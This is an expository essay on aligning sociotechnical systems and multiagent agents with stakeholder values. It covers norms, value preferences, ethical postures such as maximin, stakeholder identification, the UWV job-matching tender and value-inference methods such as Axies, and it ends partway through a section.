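# Aligning sociotechnical systems with stakeholder values, and designing agents that work within them

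## The two tasks and the terms they use

A sociotechnical system consists of people and organisations, the software agents that act for them, the resources they use, and the norms that govern how they deal with one another. Examples include a hospital that transfers patients between departments and a group of phone users whose apps share photographs and locations. Researchers in multiagent systems, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that interact with other programs and with people, study how to align these systems with the values of everyone they affect.

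*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) divided that question into two tasks. One is to specify a system that reflects the values of its stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in how it is set up or run. The other is to design individual agents that function well inside that system. The paper is a five-page research agenda with no experiments, and much of the research since then has carried out parts of that agenda.

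### Origins

Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London brought the phrase "sociotechnical system" into use in the 1950s, after studying British coal mines where new machinery had broken up the small teams miners used to work in. They concluded that redesigning a workplace's tools also redesigns its social arrangements, so the two should be planned together.

Multiagent researchers came to a similar view through logic. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, gave them a way to state what a program ought to do, and some of them also modeled institutions of agents governed by rules. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, take from that work a distinction between regimentation and regulation. Regimentation means building the software so that an unwanted action cannot happen, while regulation means stating a norm that agents are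 free to keep or break. They argue that real systems need some of each and that the trade-off between them is a hard design problem.

Both papers also criticise the AI ethics of their day for concentrating on one machine facing one choice, or on bias in one algorithm's decisions. Writers on self-driving cars often used the trolley problem from philosophy, in which someone must either let five people die or save them by killing one. Chopra and Singh regard surveys of opinion on such dilemmas as "little more than parlor games". They point out that driving schools teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel and their phones out of reach, not how to resolve grand dilemmas. They would rather ask whether the system is ethical. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals bread to feed his sister's family, and both stealing and letting them starve are wrong. Chopra and Singh blame the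 society that left him only those choices. That seems right as a judgement of the society, but it doesn't help Valjean decide whether to steal.

The complaint still applies. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues find in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* that work on alignment tends to consider a single agent or to treat humanity as a monolith. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on language technology published between 2022 and 2025. When their annotators labelled the system behaviour each paper aimed for, the most frequent label was "underspecified". The annotators used only titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may be clearer in the full text, but a closer reading of part of the set also found values and populations mentioned vaguely and without definition. This is why what follows pays attention to vocabulary.

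### Frank, Grace and Harold

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Frank, a student whose phone agent, Gimli, can share his location with everyone, with common friends, with the people he is with, or with particular people he knows. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to let her know where he is whenever he is away from home. Then he meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Harold values his privacy and forbids Frank to share Harold's location publicly. Because they are together, a public post about Frank and his companion would reveal Harold's location.

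All three are **stakeholders**. A **principal** is a stakeholder who acts in the system and on whose behalf an agent acts. In *Elessar*, every person has one agent, so Frank, Grace and Harold are all principals. In other settings, some stakeholders are not principals. In a hospital transfer, Murukannaiah and colleagues count the nurse and the physician as principals but generally not the patient, who takes no part in the decisions. A designer who consulted only principals would leave out the patient.

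An **agent** is software that acts for a principal and whose actions may affect other people. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats a principal and its agent as a pair, called an actor, in which the agent supplies the automation and the principal answers for what the pair does. The more autonomous the agent, the more its principal has to answer for. For example, if Frank's agent, Gimli, reveals where Harold is, Frank has to answer to Harold for it.

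A **value** is an abstract motive by which people judge actions and outcomes. The four that matter here are pleasure, social recognition, privacy and security. Theorists of values generally hold that people everywhere recognise much the same values but rank them differently. A **value preference** is the priority a person gives one value over another in a given context. When Frank goes to Yale for a mathematics competition, he puts recognition above privacy, which *Elessar* writes as (recognition ≻ privacy, olympiad). A person's preference can change with the context. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, who is visually impaired and puts safety above privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. When a trusted friend is with him, the agent doesn't need to give up his privacy. A **value system** is a person's whole ranking or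 weighting of the relevant values.

A **norm** is an expectation between parties that someone can break and be held accountable for breaking. Frank's promise to Grace is a commitment, and Harold's demand is a prohibition. Each is directed from one party to another and applies under a condition, such as Frank being away from home. A formal notation can record the type of norm, the parties and the condition. Norms influence people from outside, unlike values, which motivate them from within. Dönmez and Falenska distinguish both from morals, which are judgments of right and wrong that carry a stronger sense of obligation than most everyday norms. For example, Frank may think it wrong to lie to Grace about where he is, whether or not he ever promised her anything.

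Values do not determine which norms to have. People who all care about privacy still have to decide who owes what to whom, and the norms they choose can leave gaps. Chopra and Singh imagine a driverless car maker that listens to its passengers' conversations to target advertisements. The company may not break any written norm, but it violates a value its passengers hold.

A **sanction** is a positive or negative response to keeping or breaking a norm. Chopra and Singh distinguish it from accountability with the example of Don, a nurse who may not give a controlled drug without a physician's prescription. Losing his bonus for breaking this rule would be a sanction, but Don would still owe the hospital an explanation. After hearing it, the hospital may punish him or, if his quick action saved the patient, praise him. Likewise, Grace can ask Frank why his location never arrived before she decides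 whether to be angry.

A **specification** collects the designer's choices. Its technical part lists the actions the software makes possible, here the four ways of sharing. Its social part lists the roles people can hold, the norms between them and the consequences of keeping or breaking those norms. A designer could regiment Harold's demand by removing the public option whenever a companion objects, or regulate it by stating a prohibition that Gimli can still break.

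An **ethical posture** is a rule for weighing stakeholders' values against each other, such as Frank's pleasure against Harold's privacy. A systemic posture belongs to the specification and covers all stakeholders; an individual posture governs how one agent responds to the people its actions affect. Murukannaiah and colleagues give two examples of systemic postures: a utilitarian posture maximises total welfare, however unevenly it is distributed, and an egalitarian posture minimises disparity in how far people get what they prefer. *Elessar* uses a third rule, **maximin**, which selects the option whose worst-off person fares best. Maximin and egalitarianism can select different options, because making everyone equally miserable satisfies egalitarianism even when another option would leave the worst-off person better off.

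The people who take part in a system don't necessarily share the posture built into it or the value preferences of those who specified it. Frank, for example, may never have thought about the worst-off person in his life.

### The six questions

Murukannaiah and colleagues break the two tasks into six research questions. The table lists each question with the task it mainly serves and the step of the work that addresses it.

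| Question | What it asks | Task | Step that takes it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | How should a designer describe a system and an agent from the standpoint of ethics? | Both | Writing the norms |
| Decision making | How can an agent take account of its user's value preferences, other people's, and the system? | Agent | Choosing an action when norms and values conflict |
| Verification | Does a specification meet its stakeholders' requirements under a stated systemic posture? | System | Choosing a set of norms and testing it |
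| Simulation | What happens when people with various postures live under the specification? | System | Choosing a set of norms and testing it |
| Learning | How can an agent find out its user's value preferences? | Both | Finding out which values people hold |
| Negotiation | How can stakeholders reach a specification that accords with their value preferences? | System | Combining value rankings and choosing norms |

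The language used to represent norms has to express deadlines, the order of events, how strong a norm is when it conflicts with another, and the context that makes a breach more or less serious. It also has to represent consent. Legal theorists disagree on whether consent is an inner choice or an act of communication that gives the other party a power. Courts can debate this after the event, but Gimli would have to decide on the spot whether Harold has agreed to anything by smiling into Frank's camera.

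The agent takes other people into account when it makes decisions. One proposal is to give the agent a counterpart of guilt, a quantity that builds up when the agent acts against the value preferences of someone affected. An agent that anticipates this guilt may avoid the action.

Verification means checking a specification by formal methods before anyone uses it. Principals are autonomous and may break any norm, so designers cannot prove that no breach will ever occur. Murukannaiah and colleagues expect designers to check the system by itself, then check each agent assuming that system is in place. They add that value preferences cannot in general be treated as expected utilities, the numbers game theory relies on. *Elessar*, which shares three authors with the agenda, still assigns numbers to values because numbers are easier to combine.

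Simulation lets stakeholders see how a specification would affect them. For example, an agent that decides how loudly a phone rings might have a specification biased towards safety over privacy. If its user travels for work and sits in meetings, the agent will make the phone ring aloud more often than an agent that balances the two values by context. It will also break more norms and draw more sanctions from the people around the user.

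Murukannaiah and colleagues are sceptical of having an agent learn people's values simply by asking them. They cite an experiment in which people's answers to hypothetical trolley questions failed to predict what they did when facing a real decision. They want the agent to learn instead from what its principal does, whether the principal approves of what the agent does, and how other people sanction it. This is also hard to reconcile with *Elessar*, whose simulated people draw their preferences from a survey of 58 university students.

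Finally, negotiation would let stakeholders bargain by offering whole specifications, which the other side can accept, reject or counter depending on how well each one serves their values. People's demands often conflict more than their reasons do. Grace might start by demanding a full account of where Frank is and with whom, while Harold demands that Frank's phone stay off. If Grace wants to know that Frank is safe and Harold wants to stay out of public view, a norm under which Gimli tells only Grace could satisfy both.

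Murukannaiah and colleagues say that a designer must identify the stakeholders, but none of the six questions covers how to do this or how to decide who counts as affected. The questions also leave out what to do once the system is running. Chopra and Singh had already defined when a running system is ethical. From the point of view of given values, a system is ethical at a given time if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. A system can therefore stop being ethical, and two systems can each be ethical by their own values but unethical by the other's. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues focus on the running system and ask how to keep norms and values aligned while both change.

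### Why neither task does the work of the other

Suppose Gimli serves Frank perfectly. In Times Square, Frank ranks pleasure above privacy and wants people to see where he is, so Gimli posts publicly that he is there with Harold. Grace sees the post, which keeps the promise to her. Frank has what he wanted, and only Harold loses out, because Gimli has broken his prohibition. Gimli did not misunderstand Frank. Murukannaiah and colleagues allow for this possibility when they note that an agent may wrongly carry out an ethical instruction or correctly carry out an unethical one.

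Ajmeri and colleagues measured the effect of such loyalty in a simulated society of 580 agents. Some runs used agents that considered only their own user's value preferences, which is how the researchers say location sharing works on social networking sites. Other runs used *Elessar* agents, which weigh the preferences of everyone present. The score for the worst-off person in an interaction averaged −1.138 with the first kind of agent and −0.568 with Elessar agents, and the average across the society rose slightly, from 1.226 to 1.305. The researchers fixed in advance how much each person gains or loses from each sharing policy, and 81% of the students who supplied the preferences were men. The results therefore apply if people's satisfaction works roughly as assumed, and they are weaker evidence of how real people would feel.

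A more considerate agent would solve the Times Square case, but only because the system contains Harold's prohibition and treats it as legitimate. If Harold instead forbade Frank to tell anyone, including Grace, where he and Harold are, and Grace's norm required Frank to say who is with him, every option would break a norm. Gimli could pick the lesser breach, but no improvement to Gimli would remove the conflict, which is a smaller version of Valjean's predicament. Somebody would have to change the norms, perhaps by letting Frank report his own whereabouts without naming his companions.

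Good norms, in turn, fail when agents cannot apply them. The original two norms are compatible because sharing only with Grace satisfies both. An agent whose only settings are public and off cannot do this, so it must wrong either Grace or Harold. An agent with all four settings may still fail to notice that Harold has arrived, and so keep using a policy that was harmless while Frank was alone. Murukannaiah and colleagues stress that a sociotechnical system exists only in what its principals, agents and resources do, not as a separate program running above them, so a norm that no agent represents has no effect on what the agents do.

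An agent can follow every norm and still have several options to choose from. At the mathematics competition Frank is alone, and he keeps his promise to Grace whether Gimli posts publicly or tells only Frank's friends. Posting publicly gives Frank more recognition, telling only friends gives him more security, and the norms don't determine which is better. For this reason, Ajmeri and colleagues call compliance with norms a weak standard for ethics. Their agents also rank the options numerically by how well each serves the values of everyone involved. In Times Square, sharing only with Grace ranks highest.

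### Direct and social alignment

Writers on AI governance make a distinction that looks similar. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) say that an AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference is externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

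Two of their examples illustrate the distinction. Ted wants a program that screens job applications without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark asked, but it is a failure of social alignment. Gimli's public post from Times Square is also a failure of social alignment.

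Direct and social alignment don't correspond neatly to the design of agents and the design of systems, because the agent that Murukannaiah and colleagues want must attend to people other than its user. Direct alignment is only part of that agent's job, since Gimli has to learn what Frank values before it can weigh that against anything else. Social alignment draws on both tasks, and Korinek and Balwit's remedies divide the same way. Society can place norms on operators and rely on them to keep their systems in order, or it can place norms directly on the AI systems. Korinek and Balwit favour adding norms on the systems themselves as those systems gain discretion, partly because this makes some misconduct easier to catch. For example, a lending algorithm is easier to test for bias than a group of loan officers. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues keep accountability with the principal even when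 the agent is highly autonomous. This is compatible with placing norms on AI systems, since a norm can constrain what Gimli does while Frank remains accountable for it.

The two accounts differ more in how they treat disagreement. Korinek and Balwit hold that a society's preferences rank only some of the available choices. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but have no shared view on how B compares with C, and the larger the group, the less of the ranking it will agree on. For Korinek and Balwit, social alignment requires an AI system to respect the part of the ranking that people agree on. Most people would probably accept that telling Grace alone is better than broadcasting Harold's location against his wishes, but they would disagree about whether Grace is entitled to know that Frank is with Harold. An ethical posture is meant to cover cases like the second by stating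 in advance how to weigh people's conflicting wishes.

Stating a posture does not justify it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes jointly aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value, objects that extending alignment to society "admits many possible objectives and priorities". LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance for a related reason, which is that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed. A utilitarian Gimli and a maximin Gimli could treat Harold quite differently while each followed its specification. Which one Harold gets depends on who wrote the specification and whether anyone consulted him.

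## Deciding whose values count and where the system ends

Somebody has to recognise Harold as a stakeholder before anyone can consult him. Choosing the stakeholders is the first design decision, because designers measure only stakeholders' values and give only stakeholders a say in the norms. Leaving someone out is also hard to notice later, since nobody collects evidence about that person.

### Listing the stakeholders

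Murukannaiah and colleagues list patients, doctors, nurses and the hospital itself as stakeholders in their hospital-transfer system. For a system that governs phone calls, they list the caller, the person receiving the call, and the people and organisations nearby, such as a library that wants phones to stay silent. A loud ringtone affects the library even though it is not a party to the call.

Value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, gives designers a way to look for the people a technology affects. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't but are affected by its use. A physician who enters a transfer request is a direct stakeholder, and the patient whom the hospital then moves is usually an indirect one. Design teams easily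 hear from direct stakeholders, because users test the product and complain about it, but they have to seek out indirect stakeholders.

A principal in a system can be an indirect stakeholder of one technology within it. Harold is a principal in the location-sharing system as a whole but never interacts with Gimli, so a designer working only on Gimli could easily overlook him.

To help fill in the list of stakeholders, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) suggest in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that a development team ask whom the system is meant to serve, who will administer it, whom it affects indirectly, and who can withdraw from it. In the hospital, the question about indirect effects might bring in the patient's family and another patient waiting for the same bed. Dobbe and colleagues also count people outside the intended user base whom the system burdens, and they mention animals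 and the environment. Such a list has no natural end, so a workable rule is to stop when another name would no longer change any requirement. The designer may have to ask people before knowing whether it would.

Stakeholders whose values are included may still have unequal influence. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) describes a machine that reaches moral decisions by combining the norms of several stakeholders, who may hold different values and even different ethical theories. The order in which they submit their norms can matter. If the manufacturer and the legal system go first, the user can write norms already knowing theirs, which may be an unfair advantage.

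### One system, four boundaries

Who belongs on the list also depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the system. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that had not yet been built. UWV, the Dutch public employment service, had published a tender for software to match jobseekers with vacancies by skill. Six of the tender's 17 documents set out what the system should do.

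If the system is defined as just the algorithm, it takes in profiles and vacancies and produces matches. The only parties are UWV and its supplier, and jobseekers appear only as data. Even within this narrow boundary, de Troya and colleagues found that UWV expected standardised data to improve the quality of the matches but set no measure of quality, no minimum score and no requirement to compare results across groups. Software that worked well for accountants and badly for cleaners could therefore have met the specification.

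A wider boundary includes the caseworkers who would use the matches. UWV wanted them to be able to suggest adjustments to the supplier, but it is unclear from the tender whether they would see why the software proposed a match. Without that explanation, a caseworker might correct one odd result and miss a pattern of discrimination. The software could also replace the face-to-face conversations in which caseworkers learn about a jobseeker's circumstances.

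Adding the appeals process makes jobseekers principals in the system, rather than only records in it, because they can file complaints. The tender included no complaints procedure for jobseekers and no training for the staff who would handle complaints. De Troya and colleagues accept that UWV may already have a complaints office, but its staff might not understand the new software well enough to help.

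The widest boundary includes the law and the public it protects. The tender covered privacy law in some detail but never mentioned non-discrimination law. UWV has to obey that law anyway, but the specification didn't require the supplier to check for bias or plan a response if it appeared. This boundary also includes employers, because poor matching could leave them with fewer qualified applicants. The tender shows what a buyer thought to ask for, but it can't show that the finished system would harm anyone.

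### Human and machine decisions in sequence

A wider boundary can also change the diagnosis when a system goes wrong. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, recommend mapping an institution as a pipeline of human and machine decisions, each feeding the next. Their map of American criminal justice runs from policing through pretrial detention and sentencing to treatment and parole.

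They illustrate the point with a tool that flagged high-risk cases for child-welfare caseworkers. The tool was more accurate than the previous practice, but caseworkers overrode it more often than the evidence justified, and its developers did not yet know why when they published. An audit of the model alone would have found the improvement in accuracy but missed the overrides.

Sometimes the system boundary has to include past decisions. Police discover more crime where they patrol more. If software sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, the records grow fastest where police already watch. In simulations, this loop can keep reinforcing itself, so that two people who commit the same offence face very different odds of discovery. Osoba and colleagues trace the fault to earlier surveillance decisions, which someone examining only the current software would miss.

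The purpose of risk assessment can also shift along the pipeline. In 1994 Virginia introduced a sentencing risk instrument designed to divert 25% of the lowest-risk offenders to penalties other than prison. In 1999 the state developed another to identify the highest-risk offenders, and high-risk sex offenders could then receive sentences up to three times as long. A designer in 1994 would have been thinking about defendants who could benefit from a score, but five years later a score could add years to a defendant's sentence.

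A map of the system helps designers see remedies other than a better algorithm, such as closer oversight or compensation for people an imperfect tool has harmed. Osoba and colleagues admit that such research, including their own, often reverts to using the map to pick single algorithms to audit. They also report no trial in which mapping a system improved it.

### Choices that no technical criterion settles

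Even a complete map of the system doesn't settle what the system should be for. Osoba and colleagues reject the assumption that every application has one controlling value that researchers can discover. Dobbe and colleagues develop this idea using the philosopher Ruth Chang's notion of a hard choice, in which the options are on a par. Such options are comparable in importance, but no common measure makes one better than the other or makes them equal. UWV, for example, might have to choose between a complex model that finds more suitable jobs and a simpler one whose matches a caseworker can explain. Testing the models' accuracy would inform that choice but not settle it. Chang had a single person's decision in mind, but the choice becomes political when it involves several stakeholders with unequal power.

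Dobbe and colleagues argue that common responses to this problem each cover only part of it. They illustrate this with the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Someone who believes there is an exact but unknown number will gather more data, and researchers who learn people's preferences from their behaviour take a similar approach. Someone who believes no description could ever be complete may refuse to let the system classify people at all. Someone who thinks a community's usage determines what a word means will look for an agreed standard, such as a fairness metric. Dobbe and colleagues want designers to make room for all of these responses and for open dissent.

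That creates a dilemma between inclusion and resolution, because each new party can make the outcome more legitimate but agreement harder to reach. Their rule is to settle in advance any question that would stop the system from working if left open, and to leave the rest to stakeholders. The rule is sensible, but the developer or the buyer will usually decide which questions to settle in advance. The matching software would run without a complaints procedure, so a buyer could apply the rule in good faith and still postpone that question forever.

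Another dilemma concerns exit and voice. People can sometimes leave a system they dislike, and when they can't, they need a way to change it. Someone who depends on a public employment service can't easily go elsewhere, which strengthens their claim to be heard. If dissent persists and no consensus emerges, Dobbe and colleagues would keep open the option of not building the system. Their framework is conceptual, and they do not report a team using it.

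### The abstraction traps

Computer scientists routinely describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a practice they call abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that it misleads researchers who try to build fair algorithms, because fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, not of the tools inside them. They describe five ways this happens, which they call traps. Their main example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A judge sees the score and then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

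The table follows the order in which Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps, starting with whether to build anything.

| Trap | The failure | What avoiding it would take in the court example |
|---|---|---|
| Solutionism | Overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no technology | Compare the tool with existing practice and with policies that remove the need for it, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes |
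| Ripple effect | Missing how a new tool changes people's behaviour and the values of the institution | Run a pilot study of how judges respond to the scores |
| Formalism | Treating a contested idea such as fairness as if a formula could capture it | Give defence attorneys a formal way to contest a score, and work with people who usually have little influence |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a setting with different needs | Check the tool's assumptions against the local court and state its intended uses |
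| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that has to be fair | Include the judge's response and assess who ends up in detention |

The framing trap can invalidate a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a developer guarantees that racial disparity will stay below a certain level if the court uses particular cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. A judge who follows the recommendations only some of the time has in effect moved the cut-offs, so the guarantee may no longer hold, and it may be meaningless if the judge departs from the recommendations more often for one group than for another.

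The formalism trap arises partly because mathematics can show that definitions of fairness conflict but not which one to use. Journalists at ProPublica criticised a risk score called COMPAS because its error rates differed between groups, and its maker replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Selbst and colleagues add that legality often depends on procedure. Firing a worker because of race is illegal, but firing the same worker for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a formula based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two cases.

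Research on sociotechnical systems addresses the framing trap better than the formalism trap. Its models already include people, organisations and norms, and a norm can specify who owes whom an explanation. But an ethical posture such as maximin is itself a formula for fairness. Selbst and colleagues accept that designers will use mathematics, but ask them to treat each definition of fairness as one group's answer to that group's problem. In practice, designers would have to record the value judgements behind a posture and give others a way to revisit them.

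De Troya and colleagues reply that people cannot run a large organisation without abstraction. A data scientist and a caseworker each need a simplified picture of the other's work. They would look for the omissions that cause trouble, which they call misabstractions. An analyst names the frame, the factor that designers left out, the mismatch between the design and where it is used, the limitation this creates, and the consequence. For the missing complaints procedure, the frame is the organisation and the factor is a jobseeker's need to contest unfair treatment. The supplier never learns of this need, jobseekers struggle to complain about the software, and poor recommendations go uncorrected.

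The method depends on knowing what to look for. De Troya and colleagues could draw on a large body of research on discrimination in hiring. A team without that knowledge could complete all five steps and still miss the omission that matters. Selbst and colleagues concede that designers cannot include everything, and suggest a boundary around at least one technical and one social element. A diagram of UWV's software and its caseworkers would meet that low standard while leaving out jobseekers.

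### Consultation after the decision

Inviting people to take part can legitimise a decision that somebody has already made. Sherry Arnstein made this criticism of American city programmes in 1969, classing consultation without a share of power as tokenism. If UWV had waited until after publishing its tender to ask jobseekers for their views, they might have improved the wording of a match, but it would have been too late to argue that the money should go to more caseworkers. UWV could still have said that it had consulted them.

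Selbst and colleagues also warn that researchers can become "accidental kingmakers", because groups may become "relevant" simply by already knowing the researchers or having a public voice. They point to the risk of what sociologists of technology call rhetorical closure, in which the groups involved declare a problem solved and move on. Groups could use a consultation report this way, just as they could use a fairness formula.

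Defenders of participation can answer that these are faults of timing and power. Dobbe and colleagues want stakeholders to help decide what the problem is, with channels for dissent at each later stage and regular public updates on design changes. To do this, UWV would have had to involve jobseekers before writing the tender, give them some power over whether to issue one, pay for their time and accept delay. The organiser of any consultation should be able to name a decision that an objection could still change.

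Better timing does not help people who don't know that a system has affected them. A jobseeker who never sees a suitable vacancy has no reason to complain about it. Someone else has to look for such effects, for example by comparing results across groups, which UWV's tender failed to require. Advocacy organisations can speak for these people, though the designer then has to ask whom each organisation represents.

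### Whom alignment researchers specify

Dönmez and Falenska's July 2026 review of 281 papers gives some idea of how often researchers leave these questions open. They started with 37,260 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, and kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two keywords from a list that included "alignment", "value" and "moral". They then used software to group these papers by topic and removed groups clearly about something else, such as medical text or code generation. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged 497 to be about alignment. Of those, 281 dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus.

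Grouping the 281 abstracts by vocabulary indicated what researchers align systems to. The largest group, with 75 papers, optimised systems for people's preferences, usually ratings of a system's answers. Another 66 papers dealt with values, morals or culture, 45 with bias and fairness, and 32 with safety against harmful use. The rest covered personalisation (25), transfer between languages (21) and factual reliability (17). The annotators' labels gave safety much more prominence, so the exact shares depend on the method.

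Dönmez and Falenska conclude that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to whether systems fit the values and morals of particular populations. Yet 66 papers, nearly a quarter of the set, deal with values, morals and culture. The larger weakness is that papers describe those values and populations vaguely and seldom use any theory of values or norms to justify their design choices. Safety researchers often take standards from existing datasets without checking whether criteria developed with one population suit another.

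The search covered only English-language work from one research community. Dönmez and Falenska also dropped "norm" as a keyword because it brought in too many irrelevant papers, so the counts are a poor measure of how much attention norms receive. We can infer little from them about multiagent research, where norms are central.

Their recommendations would apply in either field. Researchers should state whose judgements their data represent, how they handled disagreement and how far they expect the results to generalise. Their models of stakeholders should include communities and people who never use the system but are affected by it. A team that trained Gimli on ratings from phone owners would have to disclose that it had asked people like Frank but nobody in Harold's position.

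## Finding out which values people hold and how they rank them

Once a designer has recognised Harold as a stakeholder, somebody has to find out what he values. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) calls this value inference. It starts with identification, which establishes the values that matter in a context, followed by estimation, which establishes how each person ranks them. Combining the rankings is a later step with its own problems.

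Mistakes in identification lead to mistakes in estimation, because nobody can rank a value that is missing from the list. If Frank's app asks only about pleasure, recognition, privacy and security, a friend who cares mostly about fairness cannot say so.

### General lists and their critics

The quickest way to identify values is to use an existing list. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, express similar motives and opposite values, such as conformity and self-direction, conflict. The list is meant to apply in every culture and situation, and it helps researchers explain broad tendencies such as political activism or openness to immigration.

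Critics object that general values such as security and self-direction are too broad to guide the design of a particular system. *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, gives the example of a town planning its move to green energy. Officials could ask residents whether they put security above self-direction, or whether they put preserving the landscape above energy independence. The second question is probably easier to answer, and the answer is more useful for deciding where to build wind turbines.

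A general ranking can also mislead because people's preferences change with context, as Charlie's preferences do when a friend travels with him. The meaning of a value also depends on context. Privacy can mean being left alone or controlling who receives information about you, and Harold cares about the second in Times Square. Experts also drew up the general lists without involving the people whose values a designer wants to know.

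Value sensitive design involves stakeholders directly. One team, for example, observed users' everyday sensory experience of a home energy management system. Such methods usually reach only a few people, which is a problem if the stakeholders are a whole country.

### How Axies builds a list

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues designed a method called Axies to draw a list of context-specific values from thousands of written opinions. People decide what counts as a value as they read opinions selected by language-processing software.

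The process starts with a collection of opinions about one context. The researchers used two Dutch consultations from spring 2020, in which citizens chose among policy options within the government's constraints and could explain their choices. One consultation, on which COVID-19 restrictions to lift, produced 59,461 usable opinions. The other, on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, produced 3,221. One participant wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again, arguing that loneliness was killing more people than the virus. The participant didn't name a value, but a reader can infer a concern for mental health.

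In the next stage, exploration, several annotators work separately. The 59,461 opinions are too many for anyone to read, so the software tries to show each annotator something new. It converts every opinion into a list of 768 numbers, arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same for each value an annotator records, using the value's name and keywords. For each unread opinion, it then measures the distance to the closest item among the opinions the group has seen and the values this annotator has recorded. It shows the annotator the opinion with the greatest distance.

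Suppose the group has read about lonely nursing-home residents and an annotator has recorded the value "mental health". An opinion about keeping the economy going would then come before another about loneliness, because the latter is similar to both the opinions already read and the recorded value. After reading each opinion, the annotator can add a value, revise an earlier one or move on. The software suggests related keywords and plots the annotator's progress. The annotator stops when a long run of opinions has added nothing, and can then look up opinions similar to a particular value to refine it.

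During consolidation, the annotators work together to merge their lists of values. Comparing every pair would be exhausting, so the software presents the most similar pair first. The annotators explain what they meant by each value and can consult the original opinions as a reminder. They can then merge the two values, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them unchanged. Finally, they check the list against Schwartz's criteria for a value, except his requirement that it apply in all contexts, and write a goal for each value. For example, the goal for mental health is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

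The software measures how similar sentences are but doesn't separately measure how unusual a value is. An opinion that expresses a rare value in familiar words could therefore be so far back in the queue that the annotators stop before reaching it.

### How well Axies worked

The researchers tested the method with 80 people. Six of them, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers working on values, split into two groups, and each group produced a list of values for each context. Exploration took each annotator a little over an hour on average, and each consolidation took about two hours. The COVID lists had 11 and 9 values, and the energy lists had 14 and 13.

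Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy then rated every value, including Schwartz's ten, without knowing which list it came from. They scored from 1 to 5 how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about that value. In each context, the values made for it scored higher than Schwartz's. Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither set tends to score higher and 1 when every score in one set is higher than every score in the other, was 0.66 for COVID and 0.92 for energy. The gap was smaller for COVID perhaps because the pandemic affected so much of life that general values were still informative. Both differences are large, but they depend on the judgement of only two students, who discussed their disagreements before giving their final ratings.

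Another 72 people, recruited online, rated how clear the values were and used them to label opinions. They found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values, which is unsurprising because Schwartz's have been refined for decades. The least clear value on any Axies list was "distrust", which the annotators had defined as the view that governments and large companies should not solve citizens' problems.

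When labelling sentences, however, the online workers used the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where they applied. The energy lists were longer than Schwartz's, which may explain some of the difference in use, but the COVID lists were about as long as his. Agreement was low for every list, so even with a good vocabulary of values, people often disagree about which one a sentence expresses.

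Liscio and colleagues also wanted different annotators to arrive at similar lists. They compared the two groups' lists by checking which values the online workers attached to the same opinions. Every value on one list overlapped with at least one on the other, and some matches were obvious, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security". But two values counted as overlapping if they shared even one opinion, so the result shows that the lists contained related values, not that a designer would reach the same decisions with either one.

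The annotators were all highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. The researchers did not compare Axies with the same procedure without the software, so the software's contribution is unknown. The list of values also depends on who wrote the opinions. The COVID opinions came from residents in general, and Liscio and colleagues warn that the resulting values may not suit healthcare providers.

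### Asking people for their ranking

Once the designer has a list of values, they can ask each person to rank them. Surveys are cheap and reach many people, and *Elessar* used one to set its simulated users' preferences. But people answering a survey usually have to imagine a situation, and they may act differently in a real one.

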